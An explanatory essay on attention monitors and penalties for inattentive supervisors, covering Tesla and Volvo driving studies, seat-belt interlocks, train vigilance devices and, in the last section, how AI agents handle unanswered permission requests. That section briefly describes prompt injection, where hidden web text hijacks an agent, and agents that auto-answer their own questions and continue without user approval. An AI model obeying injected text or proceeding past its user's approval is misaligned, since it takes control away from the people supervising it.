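Over several weeks, a driver can learn how long a car waits before it escalates an alert, and decide how to use that time. Researchers study this by lending people cars fitted with cameras and filming their everyday driving. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest look at lockouts in ordinary use. It uses video from a long-running project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). IIHS, which gives credit for lockouts in its safety ratings, funded the analysis.

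### A month with Autopilot

Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of practice on the road.

The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, before Tesla began suspending drivers from Autosteer, so the heaviest penalty was a lockout for the rest of the trip. Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor the driver, only the steering-wheel sensor, which misses a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. If the sensor detected nothing for long enough, the car went through four stages:

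| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request for slight turning force, a flashing blue light | Nothing | Keeps driving |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Keeps driving |
| 3 | The same, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | Keeps driving |
| 4 | Large red hands and a message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | A continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

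The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10, but the car sometimes moved to the next stage sooner. Three times it jumped straight from the first stage to the last. Drivers usually ended the sequence by nudging the wheel. In about 3% of alerts, they nudged it with something other than a hand, such as a knee.

### Fewer ignored alerts, but more alerts

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 alerts, roughly one every three miles. They ended 98% of these during the silent first stage, after an average of three seconds. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those led to a lockout.

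| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The rates and lengths are estimates from statistical models. By week 4 drivers triggered about a quarter more alerts but let far fewer escalate. The total time they spent with an alert on the screen hardly changed. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths of both kinds of alert gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 in week 4.

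Mueller and colleagues also coded what drivers did from 10 seconds before each alert until 10 seconds after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Glances down or over the shoulder and activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, each rose by 9 points.

The increase in glances away may be less serious than it looks, because glances at the touchscreen fell by 8 points over the same period. Drivers may have looked at the road about as much as before, but shifted some of their other glances from the screen to a phone or a passenger. A touchscreen can itself be a distraction, and the researchers could not tell whether a driver was checking the speed or choosing music. They also analysed only the periods around alerts, so the figures do not measure distraction over whole trips.

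When drivers' hands were off the wheel at the start of an alert, they took about 2.8 seconds to return one in both week 1 and week 4. But drivers who let go again after an alert ended did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4, having learned how little the car required. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), David Harkey said that if people are trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

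Pnina Gershon of MIT, one of the researchers on the Tesla study, calls such responses "check behaviors", according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. A driver touches the wheel, or glances at the road if the car has a camera, just long enough to avoid an alert. Drivers on test tracks also learned the timing of alerts, but the Tesla drivers did so on their own trips, without an experimenter giving them tasks.

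The supervisor model predicts this behaviour when only the last stage carries a penalty. A driver can avoid every lockout while spending much of the trip on something else. The result does not show that drivers were avoiding the lockout, since they may have been avoiding the tones, which are also unpleasant.

### Alerts for drivers who were holding the wheel

In the first week, four out of five alerts began while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. These drivers were doing what Tesla asks, or close to it, but had not moved the wheel enough to avoid an alert. They could learn early on that holding the wheel did not prevent alerts but nudging it did. By the fourth week, fewer than half of alerts began with a hand on the wheel, so the alerts had become more accurate, but only because drivers were letting go more often.

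The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from traffic. In the 10 seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road, mirrors or windows. During the alert this fell to 56%, while glances at the touchscreen rose from 12% to 32%. The Model 3 has no display behind the steering wheel, so drivers have to look towards the middle of the car to read the request. After the alert ended, the time spent looking at the road rose back to 74%.

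An unnecessary request therefore makes driving less safe, even when the driver answers it at once. A carmaker could reduce this effect with a better sensor or a display nearer the driver's line of sight.

### The sixteen lockouts

Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any, but four of the 14 drivers had at least one. One driver had 12, another had two, and the other two had one each.

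| Week | Escalated alerts | Lockouts | Share of escalated alerts ending in lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 9 | 24% |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

The three other drivers had four lockouts between them, so the driver with 12 must have had at least five in the first week. That would be enough for a week's suspension under Tesla's current rules for cars that monitor only the steering wheel. The same driver had at least three more in the following weeks.

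After five of the 16 lockouts, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on. In two of these cases, the driver tried after 2 seconds, and in one of those two, tried again two and a half minutes later. In the other three cases, the first attempt came between two and five minutes after the lockout. Each time, the car repeated the message that Autosteer was unavailable for the rest of the drive.

Mueller and colleagues conclude from these attempts that slowing the car may not be enough for some people unless a lockout follows, since they would otherwise resume using the system straight away. They also conclude that drivers may not have seen or understood the message. That is a problem for deterrence, because a driver who doesn't know that the feature has gone for the whole trip cannot have been trying to avoid losing it, though drivers had a chance to find out after the first lockout.

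It is also unclear what the drivers had done wrong. The video showed the driver's hands clearly enough to code in only nine of the 16 cases. In eight of those nine, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first alert appeared.

The lockouts may still have been justified. The researchers counted any contact with the wheel, so a driver's hand could have been resting in their lap with a finger on the rim. Each driver failed to give a response the system accepted, despite red warnings and a tone. Some may have been asleep or absorbed in something else. Others may have thought that holding the wheel was enough, or may have pushed it too gently for the sensor. Data on where they were looking might have settled the matter, but the researchers could code glances in only five of the 16 cases.

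The lockout penalised drivers for failing to produce the signal that the car required. We don't know how often it penalised someone who was not watching the road. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes, as in newer Teslas, would tie the penalty more closely to whether the driver is watching the road.

### Did the lockouts deter anyone?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout are "effective deterrents of excessive system misuse", both in the moment and in the longer term. They note that most lockouts occurred in the first half of the study and that the driver with 12 lockouts became quicker to respond.

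Less driving is unlikely to explain the fall. First-stage alerts rose by 39% from week 1 to week 4, but their estimated rate per mile rose by only 26%, which suggests that the group used Autopilot slightly more. The driver with 12 lockouts could still have driven less.

But lockouts could have become rarer even if they deterred no one. These drivers were new to both the car and the system, and would probably have learned to respond sooner from the icons and tones alone. Someone who has at least five lockouts in one week is also likely to have fewer in the next, because the first week was unusually bad. The study had no comparison group whose cars lacked the lockout feature, so it cannot separate these explanations.

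About a quarter of escalated alerts ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks. The proportion was lower in week 4, but that figure depends on a single lockout. Lockouts therefore fell mostly because fewer alerts escalated. If drivers had mainly learned to avoid the last stage, the proportion ending in a lockout should have shrunk. Fear of a lockout could have contributed to the fall in escalated alerts by making drivers respond at the first or second stage, but so could dislike of the noise.

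The last stages of sequences that ended in lockout also got shorter, from an average of 10 seconds in week 1 to 5.7 seconds in week 4. This is also weak evidence, because the week 4 average again comes from one event and the trend was not statistically significant.

A lockout immediately stops the misuse of Autopilot, because the driver no longer has it. It is less clear whether it also stops the distraction. Across all escalated alerts, drivers spent 49% of the 10 seconds before the alert on activities unrelated to driving, and 47% of the 10 seconds after it. Most of these alerts did not end in a lockout, but many drivers seem to have gone back to what they were doing even after an insistent warning.

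The driver with 12 lockouts lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip at least five times in a week, and still had further lockouts. This is the best evidence against the current penalty, and also the best case for a stronger one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that lockouts could still protect people who are prone to misuse, and a suspension would at least have kept this driver off Autopilot for longer.

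### Stronger warnings in a Volvo

In a companion study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) looked at distraction more broadly. They followed 29 people in the Boston area who each used a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

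Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering available on more stretches of road. Group C drove after the second, which added warnings that changed from amber to red and tones that became more urgent.

The table shows the share of time on motorways and similar roads that drivers spent with their hands occupied by tasks such as eating, grooming or holding a phone.

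| | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted. Group C, which had the strongest warnings, was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. The second update should have had the opposite effect, but the groups differed in other ways. For group C, the researchers recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and group C's training emphasised the system's benefits. This group also spent more than twice as long on the road as either of the others.

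Some of the figures rest on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight of the analysed recordings, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Estimates of hands-off driving have also varied between analyses. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that the researchers revised an earlier analysis of the ten drivers in group A because of coding errors. The revised version found that these drivers were 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel after a month, whereas the later analysis of the same group found about a tenfold increase in the odds.

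The time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel resembles the Tesla result. With Pilot Assist on during the second fortnight, it averaged 11.1 seconds at a time in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C. Volvo representatives told Reagan and colleagues that shorter hands-off periods were consistent with the aim of the updates. Stronger warnings may therefore have brought hands back sooner while drivers continued to eat or hold a phone. The researchers call for more work on whether lockouts "and other punitive measures" affect engagement.

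### What owners say about reminders and lockouts

Studies that lend cars to volunteers leave out people who have chosen and paid for the system. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 telephone and online survey of 604 American owners. About 200 each used Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Only the first two systems had a lockout.

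When asked whether their system had ever switched off while they were driving and would not come back on, 44% of Super Cruise users and 39% of Autopilot users said yes. These figures overstate the number of lockouts, because at least 20 of the 165 people who said yes were describing something else, such as bad weather, a lost connection or the normal pause when a driver steers by hand. Nine Autopilot users said that their hands had been on the wheel but the sensor had not detected them, which fits the video from the Tesla study. Others readily admitted what they had done, including two Super Cruise users who had let go of the wheel to pick up food they had dropped.

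Of the people who reported a lockout, 54% were at least somewhat annoyed by it. Only about 20% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users who had received attention reminders were that annoyed by the reminders. A lockout is therefore more unpleasant than a reminder, as a penalty has to be, but only 5% of Super Cruise users and 6% of Autopilot users called it extremely annoying, and nearly half of each group were slightly annoyed or not annoyed at all. *K* in the supervisor model was apparently small for many of these drivers.

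After the interviewers explained what a lockout is for, 91% of Super Cruise users, 74% of Autopilot users and 70% of ProPILOT Assist users rated it moderately or extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention. People who reported having been locked out rated it less favorably. For example, 32% of those Autopilot users called it extremely helpful, compared with 43% of all Autopilot users. Being locked out may have lowered their opinion, particularly if a sensor error caused it, or people who already dislike such rules may be more likely to get locked out.

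In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), Mueller argued that this broad acceptance means carmakers could use reminders and lockouts more widely against distraction. Acceptance matters because customers can leave the system off, but it is poor evidence that these measures work. The question was about "drivers" in general, and people can approve of a rule they expect to restrain someone else.

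Owners' accounts of their own driving are less reassuring:

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lockout | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| Text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |

Users of the two systems with a lockout reported much more misuse than users of the system without one. The lockout is unlikely to be the cause, because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, its advertisements showed people clapping along to music, and the three groups of owners differed in age and sex. The comparison does show that a lockout alone does not make people treat a system as something they must supervise.

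ProPILOT Assist also keeps working while the driver steers within the lane, whereas Autopilot switches off and Super Cruise pauses. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a later survey in which drivers accustomed to a system that switches off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. This finding supports NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot on this point.

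Mueller and colleagues asked people who had received a reminder while doing something else whether it had changed how often they did such things. Among Autopilot users, 36% said they now did them less and 19% said more. Among Super Cruise users, only 7% said less and 10% said more. Between 2% and 6% of owners, depending on the system, had done something to stop the reminders so they could carry on, such as strapping a water bottle to the wheel. The researchers did not ask whether a lockout had changed anyone's habits, which would have been more useful than asking whether people approved of it.

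The survey also excluded 256 people who had one of the systems but never or almost never used it. Some may have had no interest in automation, and others may have given it up because of the alerts or lockouts, so the survey cannot measure how many people stopped using the systems because of these penalties.

Other surveys have found a similar mixture of approval and misuse. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) surveyed more than 1,000 drivers, and most said they would be comfortable with sensors or cameras monitoring them. Drivers who preferred hands-free steering were the most willing to be monitored, but some also said that hands-free steering would give them more opportunity to do other things while driving. Evidence of what people do with the controls is more persuasive. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, 87% of nearly 3,500 owners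 said they kept their car's attention monitor on for most or all of their drives. That monitor works independently of the automation, so owners who tolerate it may not tolerate losing a feature they enjoy.

### Larger field studies

Several field studies have followed more people than the Tesla study did, or followed them for longer. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* lent 120 drivers one of ten cars each for four weeks, but the project ended in 2018, when the systems were much less capable. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle* describes a project that filmed 30 newly trained users on their commutes for six to eight weeks, in five different cars. Neither study was designed to compare drivers who faced a lockout with drivers who did not.

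*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the largest recent collection of takeovers, with 16,446 by 364 drivers. The clips came from cars that were recording with openpilot, a driving assistance system that owners can add to many models, but factory-fitted systems were doing the driving in about two thirds of them. The researchers examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along the lane or behind another car. Where drivers braked or steered, they had begun before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases. Most were therefore intervening on their own initiative, as partial automation requires.

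In 2,031 cases in the data, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to a possible collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took over. These drivers had mostly chosen to take control, so a distracted driver who suddenly has to steer because the car withdrew its assistance as a penalty could plausibly fare worse.

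Each clip lasts only 20 seconds, which is too short to show whether a driver becomes more careful after a lockout. People who install openpilot are also likely to be unusually interested in automation. The MIT project behind the Tesla study may provide better data. When Mueller and colleagues completed their analysis in 2024, other researchers on the project were already observing Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods to find out whether first-month habits last.

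## Older machines that penalise silence: seat-belt interlocks and train brakes

Studies of lockouts in partially automated cars cover a few weeks of driving at most, but two older devices have longer records. In the 1970s, new American cars would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Trains have long had devices that apply the brakes if the driver does not respond to an alarm.

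### The interlock on 1974 cars

In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts. NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit protection that needed no action by the occupant, such as air bags, and treated belt reminders as a stopgap. From January 1972 most new cars had a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if the car was driven off with someone in front unbelted. Owners could silence the buzzer permanently by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it so it did not retract.

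*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) describes the replacement, an interlock that NHTSA required on cars built after 15 August 1973. A sensor detected whether someone was in the seat, and a circuit kept the starter motor from running unless that person had buckled the belt or pulled it out after sitting down. The system checked this at every start, so leaving the belt permanently knotted no longer fooled it.

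Westefeld and Phillips stationed observers at road junctions in 19 cities to record which seat belts, if any, people in the front seats were wearing. The table combines their figures with those in their follow-up, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976).

| | 1974 cars: lap and shoulder belt | 1974 cars: any belt | 1973 cars: any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 64% | 76% | 27% |
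| June 1974 | 55% | 75% | 28% |
| November 1974 | 39% | 49% | 31% |
| June 1975 | 35% | 43% | 20% |

Belt use in the 1974 cars fell by more than two fifths in 16 months, but it was still about twice as high as in the 1973 cars. The difference can't all be attributed to the interlock, because the 1974 cars also had a sensor that was harder to fool and a new belt whose shoulder strap was permanently joined to the lap strap.

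### How owners got round it

Westefeld and Phillips's team interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third said someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% bypassed it at least occasionally, for example by buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it over the door handle or starting the engine before sitting down. A further 23% hadn't disabled it but wanted to, and nearly nine in ten of them said they had never got around to it.

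The supervisor model leaves out this option of making one effort to avoid every later penalty. Suppose that unplugging the sensor takes ten minutes and the interlock delays the driver by ten seconds at each start. The driver would recover the ten minutes after 60 starts, so a trial lasting a week or two could miss much of the problem. Among people who had owned the car for up to six months, 30% said the interlock no longer worked as intended because someone had disabled it, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. People who drove a lot were also more likely to have a disabled interlock.

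The interlock also annoyed people who were willing to wear a belt. It was viewed unfavourably by 59% of all drivers, and by 41% of those who usually wore both straps. About one in five drivers reported a malfunction, most often a car that would not start even with the belt fastened. Among drivers with no complaints about comfort, 72% wore both straps, compared with 7% of those with the most complaints. People who dislike belts may complain more readily, but a more comfortable belt would probably have helped too.

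### Congress ends the requirement

In 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement, after what Time's *SAFETY: A No to Belts and Bags* called the "volume and vehemence" of voters' letters. Congress passed a law that year barring NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. From February 1975 new cars needed only a light and buzzer lasting four to eight seconds.

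The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies for increasing belt use, found no empirical basis for that duration. It describes a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport in which 13.1% of drivers with the short reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. NHTSA also lost the power to require a longer buzzer because of the backlash against the interlock, and Congress did not restore it until 2012.

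For a short time, carmakers sold 1975 models with the interlock disconnected but the rest of the system intact. The light and buzzer stayed on until the driver buckled up, and the sensor still checked that the driver had sat down before buckling. Westefeld and Phillips could therefore compare owners whose cars had different systems but came from the same model year.

| System when the car was delivered | Drivers who reported wearing a belt | Drivers who reported that the system had been disabled |
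|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| No warning system | 24% | – |

Drivers with the continuous buzzer reported more belt use than drivers with the interlock. Observers had also seen some of these drivers on the road, and 65% of those with the continuous buzzer were wearing a belt, compared with 50% of those with the interlock. The groups were not randomly assigned and bought their cars at different times, so the buyers may have differed. Still, the result suggests that the better sensor and belt, rather than the blocked starter, could explain much of the improvement in 1974.

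Ownership also affects how well a device appears to work. Before the interlock became compulsory, another study for NHTSA tested several systems in rental cars. According to the Transportation Research Board, drivers wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about half of trips with either of two buzzer systems, and 56% with the interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. But when Robertson observed privately owned 1972 cars, belt use was 25% with the buzzer and 23% without it. Renters have little reason to disable a buzzer in a car they will return in a few days.

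### Modern experiments with part-time belt users

By 2022 about 92% of Americans in front seats wore belts, so researchers now have to look for people who don't. For *The effect of a gearshift interlock on seat belt use by drivers* (2018), Kidd, Singer and colleagues recruited 32 people who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt and admitted they did not always wear one. Half drove for a week with a reminder that chimed briefly and then for a week with a gearshift interlock, which kept the car from going into gear until the driver buckled up. The other half had the brief reminder in both weeks.

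*The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019) added 49 similar drivers and combined the results. The brief reminder was three seven-second chimes. The table shows how much more people wore belts with each of the other devices than with the brief reminder.

| Device | Drivers assigned to it for the second week | Belt use compared with the brief reminder |
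|---|---|---|
| Chime lasting 90 seconds | 17 | 30% higher |
| Chime lasting until the driver buckles up | 16 | 34% higher |
| Speed limited to 15 mph until the driver buckles up | 16 | 33% higher |
| Gearshift interlock | 16 | 16% higher (not significant) |

The groups were small, so the first three results are effectively the same. Drivers assigned to the speed limiter also had the 90-second chime in their first week instead of the brief one, which makes that comparison less direct. Even so, blocking a function did not clearly work better than a persistent sound in this experiment, in the rental cars or in the 1975 models.

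According to Kidd in IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), many people just forget their belt, and a persistent sound is enough to remind them. People who strongly object to wearing one find a way round an interlock. Six people got round the gearshift interlock by sitting on a buckled belt, waiting for the system to deactivate or unbuckling once they were moving. More people got round the speed limiter than the audible reminders.

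The interlocks were less unpopular than in 1974. About 80% of participants in the gearshift study found that device acceptable, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, but only 32% favoured one that blocked the ignition. After the 2019 experiment, participants rated interlocks less acceptable than reminders. In a companion study, people who tried each device on a short drive rated interlocks and reminders about equally.

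Kidd and colleagues also lent the car to 16 people who said they always wore a belt. The gearshift interlock initially blocked all of them because they tried to shift into gear before buckling up. Two participants said the speed limiter suddenly slowed the car after mistaking groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger, and two felt that a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

*Human Factors Research on Seat Belt Assurance Systems* (Bao, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger field test for NHTSA, which confirms that interlocks can change behaviour. The researchers lent cars to 48 part-time belt users for three weeks. Half the drivers had a transmission interlock and half had a 15 mph speed limiter, and both systems were switched on after the first week. Unbelted driving time fell by about 14% and unbelted trips by about 20%. Eight drivers cheated while the systems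 were on, all of whom had worn a belt for less than 90% of their driving time in the first week. The test did not include a persistent chime, so it cannot show whether one would have worked as well.

NHTSA has since chosen the persistent sound. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a front-seat warning that keeps sounding above 10 km/h until the person buckles up. The agency wanted a warning noticeable enough to work but not so intrusive that people would try to disable it. Its interim rule of the same name (2026) gives carmakers until September 2028 to comply.

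### Dead man's controls and vigilance devices

A train driver using a dead man's control must keep holding a lever or pressing a pedal, or the brakes come on. This protects the train if the driver collapses and releases the control, but the control can stay down by accident or because someone has wedged it in place. Wikipedia's *Dead-man's vigilance device* explains that engineers responded with a version that the driver must release and press again at intervals.

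The modern American version is the alerter, which the Code of Federal Regulations (*49 CFR 229*) defines as a device that monitors the driver's use of the controls. If no control changes for a set time, the alerter gives a series of visual and audible alarms. If the driver still neither moves a control nor presses the reset, it triggers a "penalty brake application" that stops the train.

The rule, which FindLaw reproduces in full, sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds, which is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers about two thirds of a mile, or just over a kilometre, between the last input and the audible alarm, whatever its speed. Below 20 mph the interval is about two minutes. On newer locomotives, a visual signal must appear at least five seconds before the sound.

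Despite its name, the penalty brake is mainly a safety stop, since it would protect the train even if the driver had lost consciousness. The added penalty falls on a driver who responds just after the brakes come on, because the train still comes to a halt, whereas a Tesla driver who takes the wheel while the car is slowing can drive on. The train driver then has to reset the system and wait for the air brakes to recharge before setting off, which takes time on a long freight train.

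### Answering while nearly asleep

On 2 March 2024, two iron ore trains were queuing to unload near Port Hedland in Western Australia. The driver of the second train moved off slowly, intending to stop 200 metres behind the first, but ran into the back of it at about 12 km/h. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) reports that the driver had acknowledged four audible alerts in the last few minutes, the final one 14 seconds before the impact. Each acknowledgement stopped the system from applying the brakes as a penalty for not responding.

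The driver remembered none of the alerts and thought they must have had a microsleep. The driver had more than 30 years' experience, was on their fourth night shift in a row and had been sleeping badly. The ATSB warns that drivers can get so used to a vigilance system that they press the button by reflex. Such systems can detect a driver who is absent or completely incapacitated, but are less effective when the driver is tired or distracted.

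ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) describes an earlier, fatal collision in December 2019. The driver, working alone at night, had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The driver then passed a yellow signal and a red one without slowing, and hit a stationary grain train 800 metres beyond the red signal. The vigilance system gave a visual alarm after 40 seconds without input and an audible one 10 seconds later, and was set to apply the emergency brakes if the driver still did not respond. The driver's responses to the alarms became slower over the last 35 minutes but always came soon enough to prevent emergency braking.

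The train passed the red signal at 72 km/h, a speed at which it would travel a kilometre in the 50 seconds between the driver's last input and the audible alarm. This delay alone meant that a driver who fell asleep just after resetting the system could have passed the signal and reached the other train before the alarm sounded.

Sometimes another machine resets the alerter instead of the crew. In 2014 two freight trains collided near Hoxie, Arkansas. NTSB, the American accident investigator, concluded that the crew of one had fallen asleep. They had switched on an automatic horn that kept repeating its warning pattern. According to KSL's *NTSB: Crew fatigue main reason behind fatal 2014 train crash*, each cycle reset the alerter as if somebody were awake. American rules count moving the horn control as a sign of activity. The railway regulator later issued guidance on requiring a manual reset.

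These investigations show that the failure can happen but not how common it is, because investigators study the trains that crashed, not the ones whose drivers woke up at the alarm or whose brakes stopped them safely.

### What carries over to supervising automation

A seat belt only has to be fastened once, and it then protects the driver whether or not they think about it again. A sensor can check that it is fastened fairly well, although people still sit on buckled belts. Attention has to continue, and answering an alert shows at most that the driver was attentive at that moment. Some drivers attach weights to the steering wheel, much as owners buckled the belt behind them, but an inattentive driver can also satisfy an attention monitor without any device, and even without meaning to.

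A larger penalty would not have helped in either Australian collision, just as it would not have helped the Tesla drivers who met the monitoring criteria and still crashed. A penalty can influence a driver who is deciding whether to respond, but not one who presses a button by reflex. A sleeping driver would find it harder to pass a check by an eye-tracking camera than to press a button.

The belt experiments give reason to doubt that a penalty always works better than a good alert. If most drivers who look away have become absorbed in something, a persistent alert may get them to look back at the road, as it gets people who forget their belt to buckle up. A lockout would then matter mainly for drivers who deliberately ignore the alert, and they also have the strongest reason to cheat. But none of these experiments tested a lockout. A seat-belt interlock releases the car as soon as the driver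 buckles up, whereas a lockout continues after the driver has started paying attention, so it might deter people more.

Lockouts may also provoke less anger than the 1974 interlock did. The interlock could stop any driver from starting the car on any trip, while a lockout affects only people who did not respond to an alert in time, if the sensor is accurate.

After the Port Hedland collision, the mining company BHP proposed issuing alerts at random intervals and requiring different inputs when a driver resets the system several times in a row. These changes keep the same penalty but make it harder to respond without thinking. They also make the job more tiring for drivers who were already attentive.

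## Should AI agents make unanswered requests inconvenient?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. Its user supervises it much as a driver supervises a car with partial or conditional automation. The agent does the work, sometimes asks for permission or guidance, and needs a fallback for when nobody replies. An agent that stops halfway through a task seldom endangers anyone, whereas a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, so the agent's designers have more fallbacks to choose from.

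### What agents do when nobody replies

The simplest fallback is to wait. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, pauses when it needs permission for an action or an answer to a question. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request can stay pending indefinitely in applications that other developers build on Claude Code. If the user may be away for longer than the program can keep running, it can save the session, exit and resume later. An application could also deny the request if the user is absent. The agent receives the denial with a reason and may try another approach.

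According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser also pauses and waits for the user when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of an action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment. It runs on a remote computer, so the user can start a task and then switch off their own machine.

Some agents continue without an answer, as Claude Code began to do in 2026 when a user left a question open for too long. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, explained on Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. Thariq apologised for not making the feature optional or listing it in the release notes, and added that some users had come to treat the questions as a safety gate, although the questions were not originally meant for that. Anthropic switched the feature off by default in a later release. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic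 continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that users who want the feature can set a time limit, after which the agent continues with whichever option is selected in the dialog at that moment.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can set a time limit on a question and answer the question itself when time runs out. Mercer (2026) describes a 60-second limit in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* and notes that users were still asking for a setting to turn it off at the end of July. A user of Cursor, another programming tool, made a similar request in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, because some people want the agent to wait as long as they need.

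An agent can also work on something else while it waits for an answer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a test version of Codex in which a question stays open in the background while the agent keeps working. The user can answer when convenient or skip the question. This avoids hours of idle waiting, but the agent may build on an assumption that a late answer contradicts.

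Codex can also end a run, but it does so after an automated reviewer has repeatedly refused the agent's proposed actions, not because the user hasn't responded.

None of these fallbacks includes a penalty. A user who doesn't reply may lose hours, but only because the agent cannot continue without an answer. In the supervisor model, that delay counts toward *H*, the ordinary loss from the fallback, and *K*, the penalty, is zero.

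### Pausing when the user looks away

OpenAI's earlier browser agents came closer to adding an inconvenience. ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, had a "Watch Mode" that paused the work when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat. Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, also had a Watch Mode. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) presents the mode as a defence against prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page tricks an agent into doing something its user did not ask for. On sensitive sites, the browser alerted the user, required them to keep the tab active, and paused the agent if they moved away.

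An agent pauses before a payment as a precaution, because it lacks permission to spend the money. The pause would protect the user's bank account even if it had no effect on the user's behaviour. Watch Mode also protects people in this way, because a hijacked agent can do less damage if it stops when nobody is watching. But Watch Mode stops the agent even when there is nothing to ask and nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's stated aim was that the user should "stay aware—and in control", so the pause was at least partly meant to keep the user's attention.

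The penalty was mild, since OpenAI mentions no lockout or other consequence beyond the halt. The mode also had the same weakness as a steering-wheel sensor, because a tab can be active while nobody is reading the page. OpenAI compares watching an agent on a bank's website to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The mode may also not have switched on reliably. The software developer Simon Willison tried and failed to trigger it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on a banking site.

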